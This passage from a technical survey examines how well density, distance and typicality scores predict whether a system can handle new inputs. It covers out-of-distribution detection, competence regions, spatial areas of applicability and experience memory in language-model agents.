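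Li and colleagues object that whether a point is typical depends on what one measures. The centre of the high-dimensional Gaussian is very atypical if one measures distance from the centre, but perfectly typical if one averages the coordinates, because nearly all samples give an average close to zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the test would also accept unfamiliar data whose average log-density happens to match that of the training data, which can occur when a different divergence and a different entropy add up to the same total.

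Researchers also disagree about whether typicality explains the SVHN result. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the result to errors in the models' density estimates. They assume that no image could belong to both the photographs and the house numbers. A perfect model of the photographs would then give every house number a density of zero, so the high likelihoods must come from an imperfect model. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either collection makes every image possible under both. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a more general version of the typicality test that works well on the standard comparisons, and argues from this that the likelihood failures aren't clear evidence of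 a badly calibrated model.

The dispute matters less here because typicality also misranks the two problems on the line, where the density is known exactly and there is no estimation error. The log kernel sum at 2.2 differs from the stored cases' average by 0.85, and the sum at 5.4 differs by 1.13, so the problem at 2.2, which the system can't solve, still looks more typical.

### The same problems on another scale

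Density also depends on how one writes down the inputs. If a reversible function f turns x into a new description z, the density changes by a factor:

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Density rises where f squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′. Suppose an engineer records the logarithm of each problem on the line instead of the problem itself. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so every density is multiplied by x:

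| Problem | Can the system solve it? | Kernel sum | Kernel sum × x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | yes | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| 1.3 | yes | 3.63 | 4.72 |
| 2.2 | no | 0.96 | 2.10 |
| 5.0 | yes | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 5.4 | yes | 0.73 | 3.92 |

On the original scale, 1.3 is more than three times as familiar as 5.0, but on the logarithmic scale it is less familiar, even though the problems and their solutions haven't changed. The new scale happens to rank 5.4 above 2.2, as it should, but it introduces a new mistake by ranking 0.6 below 2.2.

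Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data, a detector's result shouldn't depend on such choices, because a reversible change of description neither adds nor removes information. They prove that density methods violate this principle. For nearly any ranking of the inputs, some reversible description makes a perfect density model produce that ranking. Another description gives every input the same density. On the line, replacing each problem with the share of the known distribution that lies below it would do this, and no problem would then stand out by density or typicality. In two or more dimensions, a reversible map can also swap the densities of a familiar point and an unfamiliar one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

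Le Lan and Dinh point out that a description can mislead a detector even though nobody chooses it for that purpose, because ordinary descriptions come from processes that nobody designed for detection, such as the way a camera responds to light. They construct an image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black and a few are white. Most people would call the white pixels the outliers. But the white pixels fall in a range of colours a thousand times smaller than the range of the near-black pixels, so both groups have the same density, and a density method flags only a particular dark grey.

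Text has a related problem, although the proofs apply only to continuous inputs. The probability a language model assigns to a request can change with how the tokenizer splits the text or with the request's language. If an agent turns each task into an embedding, the choice of embedding model also sets the scale, which affects distances as well as densities.

### Comparing two sources

A density can't say where else an input might have come from. Zhang and Wischik argue that detection should be a comparison between two distributions, using the likelihood ratio

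r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

where p_in describes the familiar data and p_out the unfamiliar data. A standard theorem in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, says that for any given rate of false alarms, no other test catches more inputs from the second source. The ratio also avoids two of the difficulties above. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the incoming data cancels from the average log-ratio as well.

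The drawback of a likelihood ratio is that someone has to supply p_out. Zhang and colleagues (the critics of typicality) proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar data matter. Several successful methods make such an assumption indirectly. One trains a second model on a large mixed collection of images, another trains the second model on altered copies of the training data, and a third uses the size of the compressed image file, because simple images compress well. Zhang and Wischik show that each method amounts to a likelihood ratio with a different guess at p_out.

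Using density alone also means guessing how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. It is equivalent to using the likelihood ratio with a constant p_out, which assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere. Leake and Wilson made the same assumption when they drew test problems uniformly, and in both cases it depends on the scale.

Even the best ratio indicates only whether inputs come from a new source. If a second office started sending problems between 4.6 and 5.4 to the toy system, a good ratio would correctly flag them as coming from somewhere new, even though the case at 5.0 solves all of them.

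### What trained networks' features leave out

Li and colleagues make a broader criticism, mainly of scores that use a trained classifier's features or confidence. A network that learns to tell cats from trucks need not learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. In one test, they trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of new examples correctly. When they then gave it dogs, the features it computed for them overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.

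Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Since "dog" wasn't among the possible answers, every dog that the detector let through would have been misclassified.

Li and colleagues separated two causes of failure in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One is that the features sometimes lack the information needed to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. To measure this, they trained a simple classifier on features from both kinds of input, which a real detector can't do, and counted its remaining errors as irreducible. On a difficult set of new classes, the largest network they tried, a vision model trained on internet-scale data, still had an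 irreducible error of more than 5%.

In other cases the information is present, but irrelevant features obscure it. Using the unfamiliar data to pick out the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with one unfamiliar data set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose them in advance.

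Scores based on the classifier's confidence did poorly too. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks against three unfamiliar data sets, each time setting the cutoff to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, that cutoff also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. With a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the same kind of cutoff accepted about 95% of examples from a second data set for the same task, drawn from image captions. That result is harder to interpret. Because the task was the same, accepting an example is a mistake only if the model then gets it wrong. Measuring how often familiarity scores predict errors requires a different kind of test.

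A better density model doesn't necessarily make a better detector either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data come from a Gaussian centred at 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92 because its density falls steadily towards the right, where the unfamiliar data are. They found a similar result with real features. As they replaced the fitted covariance matrix of a Gaussian model with a cruder one, the model fit ImageNet less well but steadily improved at detecting new classes.

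They also point out that a density can be too detailed. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, with a thousand breeds of dog and ten of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. This difference doesn't help detect other animals, so a detector with that aim should use only the broader categories. A density score could be misleading in the same way if the case base holds many minor variants of one kind of task.

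### When density is the best possible score

Järve and colleagues defend density on the grounds that it is optimal when unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. In that case p_out is constant, so the likelihood ratio is proportional to 1/p_in. Ranking inputs by density then gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio, and no other score can have a higher AUROC. Uniformity depends on the scale used to describe the inputs, so the practical question is whether some description makes the unfamiliar inputs close enough to uniform. They suspect that such a description always exists, but leave the proof for later work.

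They suggested that using raw pixels caused the trouble with images, so they trained a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to remove noise) on the features of a standard image classifier. This removed the failure that started the debate. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the model's exact likelihood detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933, slightly better than the 0.927 of a nearest-neighbour score on the same features.

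The success didn't extend to every data set. The table gives average AUROCs on collections that are similar to the familiar data ("near") and very different from it ("far"):

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, exact likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
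| Kernel density | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

On ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of photographs, the diffusion model did little better than chance at detecting similar data, and a single Gaussian beat it. Järve and colleagues suggest that their model was too small or badly trained. This is plausible, but an engineer would have needed labelled unfamiliar data to notice the problem. The kernel density estimate, the method from the toy example, was close to chance on ImageNet-200 and not much better on CIFAR-10, although the nearest-neighbour score did well with the same features. For a store of embedded tasks, these results support starting with the nearest-neighbour score.

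The optimality theorem is consistent with the toy example. Suppose half of the incoming problems come from the old source, whose distribution is the kernel density, and the other half are drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. By Bayes' rule, the problem 2.2 has a 56% chance of coming from the old source, and 5.4 has a 49% chance. The density score correctly ranks 2.2 as more familiar, even though 2.2 is the one the system can't solve.

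### When coverage is only a distance cutoff

Competence models seem to avoid all this because they ask whether a case solves a problem. In many experiments, however, the test for "solves" was itself a similarity threshold. This was true of Smyth and McKenna's travel and property systems, of Leake and Wilson's sampling test and of most of Schack's work on ghost cases. If a case solves every problem within a distance τ, then

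some case solves x ⇔ the distance from x to its nearest case is at most τ.

The right-hand side is a nearest-neighbour OOD detector with a cutoff at τ. The competence model's covered region is exactly the region the detector accepts, and the estimated coverage is the detector's acceptance rate. Leake and Wilson's uniform sampling, for example, estimates how often a nearest-neighbour detector would accept a uniformly drawn input. Coverage sets and relative coverage are still useful for maintenance because they show which cases duplicate one another, but they add no evidence about whether a new problem is solvable.

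A builder of case-based systems sets the cutoff τ to the distance over which a solution should still work, while a machine-learning engineer usually sets it to accept most of the familiar data. In leave-one-out testing, the distance to the nearest remaining case is 0.2 for each of the four cases on the left and 3.0 for each of the other two. To accept at least 95% of known cases, the cutoff has to be 3.0, and the detector then accepts the entire line, of which the system can solve 36%. A cutoff of 0.2 accepts only the four cases on the left and covers 18% of the line, half of what the system can solve. Neither procedure would find the right value, 0.5, because it can't be determined from the positions of the cases.

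A competence model contains more information than a distance only if someone has tested the solves relation against actual outcomes. Suppose trials on the line show that the case at 5.0 works for problems up to 1.0 away, while the case at 1.6 works only up to 0.3 away. The system can solve a problem at 5.8, which is 0.8 from the nearest case, but not one at 2.0, which is only 0.4 from the nearest case. No single distance cutoff can reproduce this, but coverage sets can, since each case has its own. With the other four cases unchanged, true coverage under a uniform deployment is now 44%, while the distance cutoff of 0.5 still gives 36%.

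Outcomes also reveal failures on familiar inputs. The road closure in the earlier example made the system fail on every problem from 1.1 to 1.5, a range that includes the densest point on the line. The closure did not change the kernel sums or nearest-neighbour distances there, and only a test of the old solutions would have shown that they had stopped working.

Testing every case against every other stored problem takes n(n − 1) trials, or almost a million for a memory of 1,000 cases, and in many domains a person has to judge each result. An engineer can avoid most of that work by testing only pairs that are close together, on the assumption that distant cases won't help. The engineer then uses distance only to choose which pairs to test, and still determines coverage from the test results.

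## Familiarity scores checked against real errors

Two groups of researchers have tested familiarity scores against records of whether a system was right, one using image classifiers given a new kind of picture and the other using computer-made maps of the environment. Several of their scores, including nearest-neighbour distance, are the same as before, but they are now judged by the system's errors. A score does well if the system makes fewer mistakes on the inputs the score ranks as familiar, even when every input comes from a new source.

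### Image classifiers in new domains

A classifier that learned from photographs and paintings may still recognise a dog in a pencil sketch. Researchers in domain generalisation study how well classifiers perform when the classes stay the same but the source of the images, or domain, changes. An ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) detector isn't much help here, because it could correctly flag every sketch as unfamiliar and the user would then discard all the sketches that the classifier gets right.

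Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, instead tried to pick out the new images that the classifier was likely to get right. They give each input x an incompetence score s(x), which should be high where the classifier tends to fail. The competence region is then the set of inputs that score no higher than a threshold α:

competence region = {x : s(x) ≤ α}.

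A score and a threshold determine the region, so despite its name it can contain any number of mistakes, and its accuracy has to be measured. In the toy system, for example, about 45% of the answers within a nearest-neighbour threshold of 1.0 are wrong.

For a score to be useful, accuracy should fall as the score rises, which is called the monotonicity criterion. An operator can then lower the threshold to get higher accuracy on fewer answers. If a score fails the criterion, a stricter threshold may reject correct answers and keep wrong ones.

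The distance to the nearest case meets the criterion on the line, but the kernel density with a width of 0.5 does not. The system fails on every problem with a kernel sum between 1.0 and 1.27, because these problems lie just outside the stretch that the four left-hand cases solve. But it solves 87% of the problems with lower sums, between 0.61 and 1.0, most of which are close to the cases at 5.0 and 8.0.

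To compare scores, Müller and colleagues set α so that 95% of held-out images from the familiar domains fell inside the competence region. This requires no labels from the new domain, but it doesn't guarantee a particular acceptance rate or accuracy there.

The study combined nine scores, nine classifiers and 32 tasks in 2,592 experiments. Accuracy generally fell as the scores rose, and it was higher inside the competence region than over the new domain as a whole. The benefit varied a lot between scores. TerraIncognita is a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, in which each domain is a different camera location. On this collection, the nearest-neighbour score raised accuracy by 32 percentage points with 37% of the images accepted. The density of a Gaussian mixture, a model that adds up several bell-shaped distributions, raised it by 7 points with 56% accepted.

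The gains are hard to compare directly, because a score that rejects more images has more opportunity to raise accuracy. But overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on accepted and on rejected images, so dividing the gain by the share rejected gives the gap between the two accuracies. The gap is 32 / 0.63, or about 51 points, for the nearest-neighbour score and 7 / 0.44, or about 16, for the mixture density. These results are approximate because the reported figures are medians over several experiments. The nearest-neighbour score was therefore much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its advantage didn't come just from rejecting more images. However, it left the user without an answer for nearly two thirds of the photographs.

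In some domains, including the photo collection LabelMe, the scores didn't offer a good trade-off between accuracy and rejected images, and the mixture density sometimes violated the monotonicity criterion. Classifiers trained with methods meant to handle new domains were no more accurate inside the competence region than classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

Müller and colleagues also ran tests in which the new domain contained classes missing from the training data. This is harder because the right answer isn't among the classifier's options, so every such image it accepts is an error. If a fifth of the accepted images belong to unknown classes, accuracy can't exceed 80%, however well the classifier handles the rest. The score must therefore distinguish known classes in an unfamiliar style, which should be accepted, from unknown classes that may look quite familiar, which should be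 rejected. Rejecting unknown classes can be difficult, as in the network where dogs had nearly the same features as cats.

### Setting the threshold for a target accuracy

An operator would usually rather ask for 90% accuracy than for 95% of the familiar data. Müller and colleagues tried to choose the threshold for a target accuracy, but this failed in some domains. Monotonicity doesn't guarantee a target accuracy, because it only means that accuracy falls as the score rises. The accuracy at a given score can still differ between the domain used to set the threshold and the domain where the system runs.

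In the version of the toy system whose cases differ in reach, the case at 5.0 works for problems up to 1.0 away, and the case at 1.6 only up to 0.3 away. If an engineer has test results only for problems just above 5.0, accepting everything within 1.11 of a case gives 90% accuracy, since the system solves problems in the first 1.0 of those 1.11 units. If the deployed system then receives problems just above 1.6, the same threshold gives 27% accuracy, even though the score is monotone in both places.

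Two later papers make an easy fix look unlikely. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divided the gap between real and ideal abstention into five parts. They found that monotone recalibration does little to close the gap because it rescales a model's confidence but rarely changes how the inputs are ranked. A shift in the data adds a separate loss.

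The other fix could be to estimate accuracy in the new domain without labels and adjust the threshold accordingly. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting a model's performance on new data. Most did well when the data had been artificially corrupted but generally failed when it differed in natural ways. For now, an operator who needs a particular accuracy in a new domain will probably need to check some answers from that domain.

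### When distance beats confidence, and when it doesn't

A classifier also produces a confidence score, such as the probability it assigns to its chosen class. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that whether distance or confidence is better depends on how much the inputs have changed.

When inputs haven't changed at all, confidence seems to predict errors better than familiarity. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network that classified about 93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, then measured how well several scores picked out the remaining errors. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.92, while the distance from an image's features to the average for its predicted class had an AUROC of 0.82. Adding that distance to a combination of two confidence measures lowered the combination's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. This was one network, trained once, with a very simple distance, so it is weak evidence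 about better distance scores. But it shows that a familiarity score can be a poor guide to mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale when they compared 22 scores on networks trained on four image collections. Scores computed from the output probabilities were best at finding errors on familiar data. For convolutional networks, scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the unfamiliar images differed more from the familiar ones. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, most of the best scores under larger shifts measured how badly a simplified model of the familiar features reconstructs the new ones.

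However, their tests on unfamiliar collections treated every unfamiliar image as one to reject, so they can't show whether a score identifies the new images that a network would get right, as Müller's competence regions were meant to do. The results support using distance to detect a large change, but are weaker evidence for using it to decide which changed inputs to accept.

The training data can also limit which changes a distance measure can detect. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that training a network on a single domain compresses its features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain. An image from a new source can then have features close to those of familiar images, and changing the cutoff cannot recover the missing information.

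### Measuring the distance to past failures

A familiarity score usually treats all stored examples alike, but a system that keeps records of its results can do better. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, applied the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the question of whether an answer is right. The best score for this purpose is the ratio

p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. This has the same form as the likelihood ratio for detecting a new source, but the two distributions are now successes and failures, and past results can supply both.

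To approximate the ratio, they take the distance u from a new input to its kth nearest past success and the distance v to its kth nearest past failure, and calculate

score = log v − log u.

The score is high for an input that is close to successes and far from failures. In practice, the score averages the logarithms over the k nearest successes and k nearest failures, which worked slightly better.

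Suppose the toy system has recorded a failure at 2.3. With k = 1, the problem at 2.2 is 0.6 from the nearest success and 0.1 from the failure, so it scores −1.8. The problem at 5.4 is 0.4 from the nearest success and 3.1 from the failure, so it scores 2.0. One recorded failure is enough to rank these two problems correctly, whereas the kernel density with a width of 0.5 ranked them in the wrong order.

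Heng and Soh tested the score on mixtures of familiar inputs and inputs whose appearance had changed while the possible answers had not. They measured the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all acceptance rates, so lower figures are better. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, EVA is a vision model trained on labelled images, and the last column concerns a small language model that classifies product reviews:

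| Score | CLIP | EVA | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 9.8% | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| Successes against failures | 5.9% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Confidence (gap between the top two outputs) | 5.7% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Successes against failures, plus confidence | 5.0% | 4.0% | 13.8% |

Using the failures made the nearest-neighbour score much better in all three tests, but it still only roughly matched a good confidence score. Combining the two gave a modest further improvement, but this requires many past results. On ImageNet with CLIP, the combination reduced the average error from 4.8% with confidence alone to 4.0% when it used all the labelled training images, but gave almost no improvement with about one image per class.

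These findings are another reason to keep failures in a case base, as Aamodt and Plaza recommended. An agent that stores a 1 or 0 with every task already has the records it needs. If a maintenance policy deletes the failures to save space, the agent can still measure how familiar a task is, but it can't tell whether similar tasks have tended to go wrong.

### The area of applicability of a map

Ecologists and soil scientists face a similar problem. They measure something, such as the number of plant species, at a limited number of places and train a model to predict it from variables like temperature and rainfall that are known everywhere. The model can then map a whole continent, including deserts or mountain ranges where nobody took a measurement.

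Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking off the part of such a map where the model's measured error can be expected to hold. They call it the area of applicability. To find it, they calculate a dissimilarity index for every location:

1. Scale each predictor by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation in the training data.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model. One way to measure importance is to shuffle a predictor's values and see how much the model's squared error grows.
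3. Find the distance d from the new location to the nearest training point, using the weighted predictors.
4. Divide d by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Calculate the same index for each training point, but measure its distance to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold. The largest of these values, leaving out outliers, is the cutoff.

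In cross-validation, the program divides the training data into parts, or folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. An outlier here is any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile. In one of Meyer and Pebesma's illustrations, the nearest training point is 114.05 units away and the average distance is 124.1, so the index is 0.92. This is above the cutoff, so the location falls outside the area.

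The second step adds some information about outcomes to the distance. In the case study below, predictor importance ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a difference in the most important predictor counted eight times as much as an equal difference in the least important. A plain distance between embeddings does not give less weight to features that don't affect the answer.

The cutoff is also better justified than most, because cross-validation measured the model's errors at distances up to the cutoff but not beyond it. Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint had instead used the 95th percentile of the training values. OOD detectors often use 95% too, but Meyer and Pebesma chose it from six candidates because, over many simulations, it brought the average error inside the area closest to the cross-validation error.

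### How well the area held up in simulations

To check the method, Meyer and Pebesma needed maps on which the true value was known everywhere, so they invented 81 variables that depended on the real climate of Europe. They sampled each variable at 25, 50, 75 and 100 random places, three times for each sample size, which gave 972 prediction tasks. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

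On average, the true error inside the area of applicability agreed with the cross-validation error, while the true error outside it was much larger. In one detailed example, with 50 training points and values between 0 and 1, the root mean square error (a measure of typical error size) was 0.08 in cross-validation, while the true values were 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The correlation between the index and the absolute error was 0.71 with the importance weights and 0.62 without them.

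The result depends on how one chooses the folds. In another test, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, nearly every point had a close neighbour in another fold, so the cross-validation error was only 0.019 and the area was small. The true error inside that area was 0.022. When they held out whole clusters, the cross-validation error rose to 0.036 and the area became much larger, with a true error of 0.046 inside it. Both estimates were somewhat too low but roughly right for their own areas.

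The six cases on the line are also clustered, and there are too few of them for the method to work. With leave-one-out testing, the area of applicability is the whole line, but the measured failure rate is only about half the true rate for uniformly spread problems. If we hold out whole competence groups instead, the area is still the whole line, and every test fails. The measured error can match the error in use only if the distances in the tests are similar to those in use.

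Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee of them. A prediction inside the area can still be badly wrong if the model lacks an important variable, and one outside it may be right. Their simulated variables were clear functions of the climate, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. With noisier variables, distance from the training data would explain less of the error.

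The area of applicability also depends on the scale of the predictors. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm wouldn't change a random forest's predictions, but it would change the area of applicability considerably. Le Lan and Dinh found the same weakness in density scores. Importance weights reduce the influence of irrelevant variables but don't remove the dependence on scale.

### Turning distance into an expected error

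A yes-or-no area can't suit every user, because some need more accurate predictions than others. Meyer and Pebesma therefore also estimate how the error grows with distance. Cross-validation gives a dissimilarity index and a prediction error for every training point. The program sorts the points by index, calculates the typical error in a window that slides along the list ten points at a time, and fits a curve that can only rise. Users can then find the index that matches the error they can tolerate and use it as the cutoff.

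One round of cross-validation may contain few tests at long distances. To get more, the program groups the training points into clusters and holds out one cluster at a time. It repeats this with fewer, larger clusters, so the model has to predict further from its data. In the task with 500 clustered points, this extended the curve from an index of 0.50 to 0.79. This method can't extend the curve beyond the distances in the training data.

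In that task, the curve fitted the cross-validation errors well, accounting for 83% of their variation (R² = 0.83). Across all 972 simulations, however, the estimated errors inside the area accounted for only 21% of the variation in the true errors, on average. An expected error can be right for a group of locations at the same distance but still be a poor guide to the error at any one of them, which limits its use to an agent deciding about a single task.

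### What local density adds

The dissimilarity index depends on a single training point. If that point is isolated or unusual, the prediction may have little support even though the index is low. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count all the training points that fall within the area of applicability's cutoff distance from a new location, and call this count the local data point density. It is zero outside the area and at least one inside it. The R package CAST can calculate the index, the area and the density (*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, 2024).

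Schumacher and colleagues, including Meyer, tested the count on one simulated variable for Europe, using two sets of 100 training points, one random and one made up of ten clusters of ten. They chose the folds with a method that tries to match the distances in cross-validation to those between the training points and the places on the map. This method uses some information about the deployment but needs no correct answers from the new locations.

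They then fitted one curve that predicted error from the index and another that predicted it from the count, and compared both with the true errors inside the area:

| Training points | Predictor of error | R² | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Dissimilarity index | 0.57 | 0.013 |
| Random | Local density | 0.74 | 0.011 |
| Clustered | Dissimilarity index | 0.40 | 0.030 |
| Clustered | Local density | 0.71 | 0.020 |

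The last column shows how far the predicted error typically was from the true one. Density reduced this gap by a third for the clustered points but only slightly for the random ones. The count was often low where the index had predicted the error badly, so the two measures contain partly different information. These R² values aren't comparable with the earlier 21% because they are for errors averaged over small windows, which removes much of the variation between individual locations. The comparison also uses just two simulated samples. In some places, the density curve greatly overestimated the error.

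Schumacher and colleagues also mapped plant species richness in South America from 703 sample plots. In the western Amazon the index was low because each place had a similar plot somewhere in the data, but the count was also low, so the density curve predicted larger errors there than the distance curve did. No one knows the true richness everywhere, so this comparison can't show which measure is right.

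Density did better than distance here, but the mixture density did much worse than distance on the wildlife photographs. The density used here is a simple count of neighbours, while the mixture density is a model fitted to a network's features. The systems also use their data differently. A random forest averages over many training points, so extra neighbours can cancel out noise in its predictions. A system that copies one case gets no such benefit, which is why the toy system fails on 2.2 despite its many neighbours. Density is more likely to help an agent that combines several retrieved records, provided those records are relevant to the task.

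### How close this comes to a competence model

A competence model needs a solves relation, but the earlier experiments often used a similarity threshold the designer chose instead. Fitting a curve to observed errors replaces that choice with a measurement. In the original toy system, tests at many distances would reveal the limit of 0.5, which could not be found from the positions of the cases or a 95% rule.

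An engineer can also use the curve to estimate competence by collecting incoming problems, measuring each one's distance to the nearest case, reading off its probability of success, and averaging the probabilities. Only the original tests need known correct answers, and the average gives more weight to the kinds of problem that arrive more often.

What the curve lacks is any record of which case works where. In the version of the toy system whose cases differ in reach, tests on uniformly spread problems would give these results:

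| Distance to the nearest case | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 33% |
| Over 1.0 | 0% |

Averaged over the line, the curve's predictions give 44%, which is the true coverage. But the curve gives problems 5.8 and 2.4 the same 33% chance of success, because both are 0.8 from the nearest case, although the system always solves 5.8 and never solves 2.4. The average is also wrong when the mix of problems changes. The curve predicts 33% success whether all the problems fall between 5.5 and 6.0, where the system solves every one, or between 2.1 and 2.6, where it solves none.

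Coverage sets based on tested outcomes would get both right, but they need far more tests. A single curve needs only a few dozen because it pools the results of all the cases. This pooling assumes that distance relates to error in the same way everywhere. An engineer with a moderate number of results could fit a separate curve for each type of task, which would distinguish the regions around 1.6 and 5.0 without testing every pair of cases.

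## Language-model agents: does a similar past task predict success?

When a language-model agent searches its experience memory, it measures how similar the new task is to the old ones. An engineer who also recorded whether each run succeeded could fit the kind of error curve that Meyer and Pebesma fitted for maps. Recent experiments on agents haven't fitted such a curve, but several measured similarity and success in the same runs, or made the task less similar to the stored experience in controlled steps.

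### How agents look up old runs

Agents that retrieve by the cosine similarity of task embeddings typically take a fixed number of the closest records, even if none is very similar to the new task. Some systems add a minimum similarity. In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory* (Hao, Long and Zhao, 2026), each agent in a team keeps a private memory and generates a new strategy if no stored run is similar enough. The system also learns how much to rely on stored runs. It tries them with probability w / (w + 1), adds 0.5 to w when using them improves the work, and halves w (but never below 1) when it doesn't. At w = 1, an agent tries stored runs half the time, and two improvements in a row raise that to two thirds. The weight depends on how useful the memory has been so far, regardless of the new task.

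In an agent like Zhou and colleagues', the closest equivalent to "this case solves this problem" is the probability that the run succeeds after the language model reads the case. Ordinary retrieval doesn't estimate that probability. As *Springdrift* (2026) points out, it treats a record that led to ten failures the same as one that led to ten successes.

A similarity search can also miss a useful record. In an example from *Jetriever* (2026), a user mentions getting a cat, and the memory contains a conversation about lilies, which are poisonous to cats. The two share no words or obvious topic, so the search is unlikely to connect them.

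### Agents copy what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran three agents through long sequences of tasks. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It received 2,392 questions and retrieved four past runs for each. AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds. It received 2,000 tests and retrieved the most similar past situation for each. The third agent sorts network traffic into 34 categories, mostly kinds of attack. It received 1,200 tests and retrieved three records for each. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

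The agents started with 100 to 180 records. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding new ones, with these success rates:

| Rule for storing new runs | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Traffic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store runs that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

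Storing every run gave the worst result for all three agents. Yet that memory contained nearly every task the agent had seen, so it would have scored highest of the four memories on a coverage measure based on distance to the nearest stored task.

Xiong and colleagues explain this by what they call the experience-following property. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the old output. For EHRAgent, they measured the resemblance between old and new code with a plagiarism detector. They then calculated running averages of input and output similarity over the whole sequence of tasks, and the two rose together for all three agents as the memory grew. The pattern also held when AgentDriver used the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

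Running averages are weak evidence about single tasks. A growing memory contains closer neighbours, so average input similarity tends to rise over time and will appear linked to anything else that rises too. The appendix also describes AgentDriver's output similarity as a comparison with the correct path, which, taken literally, would measure accuracy rather than copying.

Xiong and colleagues got stronger evidence by rerunning AgentDriver with the same retrieved examples for each task, but with the old outputs replaced by correct ones. The similarities were therefore identical in both versions. Under the "store everything" and "language model approves" rules, the agent did worse with its own outputs, and the gap widened during the run because the agent was copying old mistakes, storing the copies and retrieving them later. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks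 the agent did better with its own outputs than with the correct ones.

Whether high similarity went with high success therefore depended on the memory. When AgentDriver's average similarity was high, its average success was also high under the strict rule but much lower under the looser rules.

Suppose the system in the toy case base fails on the problem 2.2 and stores its wrong answer anyway. If we count each stored case as covering everything within 0.5, estimated coverage of the line rises from 36% to 42%. But the system now retrieves the wrong answer for problems from 1.9 to 2.1, which it used to solve with the case at 1.6, so true coverage falls to 34%.

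Deleting a mistaken lesson from an agent's memory may not undo the damage. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) considers agents that derive general lessons from older ones, and points out that deleting an older lesson leaves the lessons derived from it in memory.

### Judging records by their results

Correct records can also be poor guides. Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for records that look similar to a new task but don't lead to a similar output. To remove such records, they delete any that the agent has retrieved several times with poor average results on those tasks. For EHRAgent with the strict check, the threshold was an average success rate of 70%.

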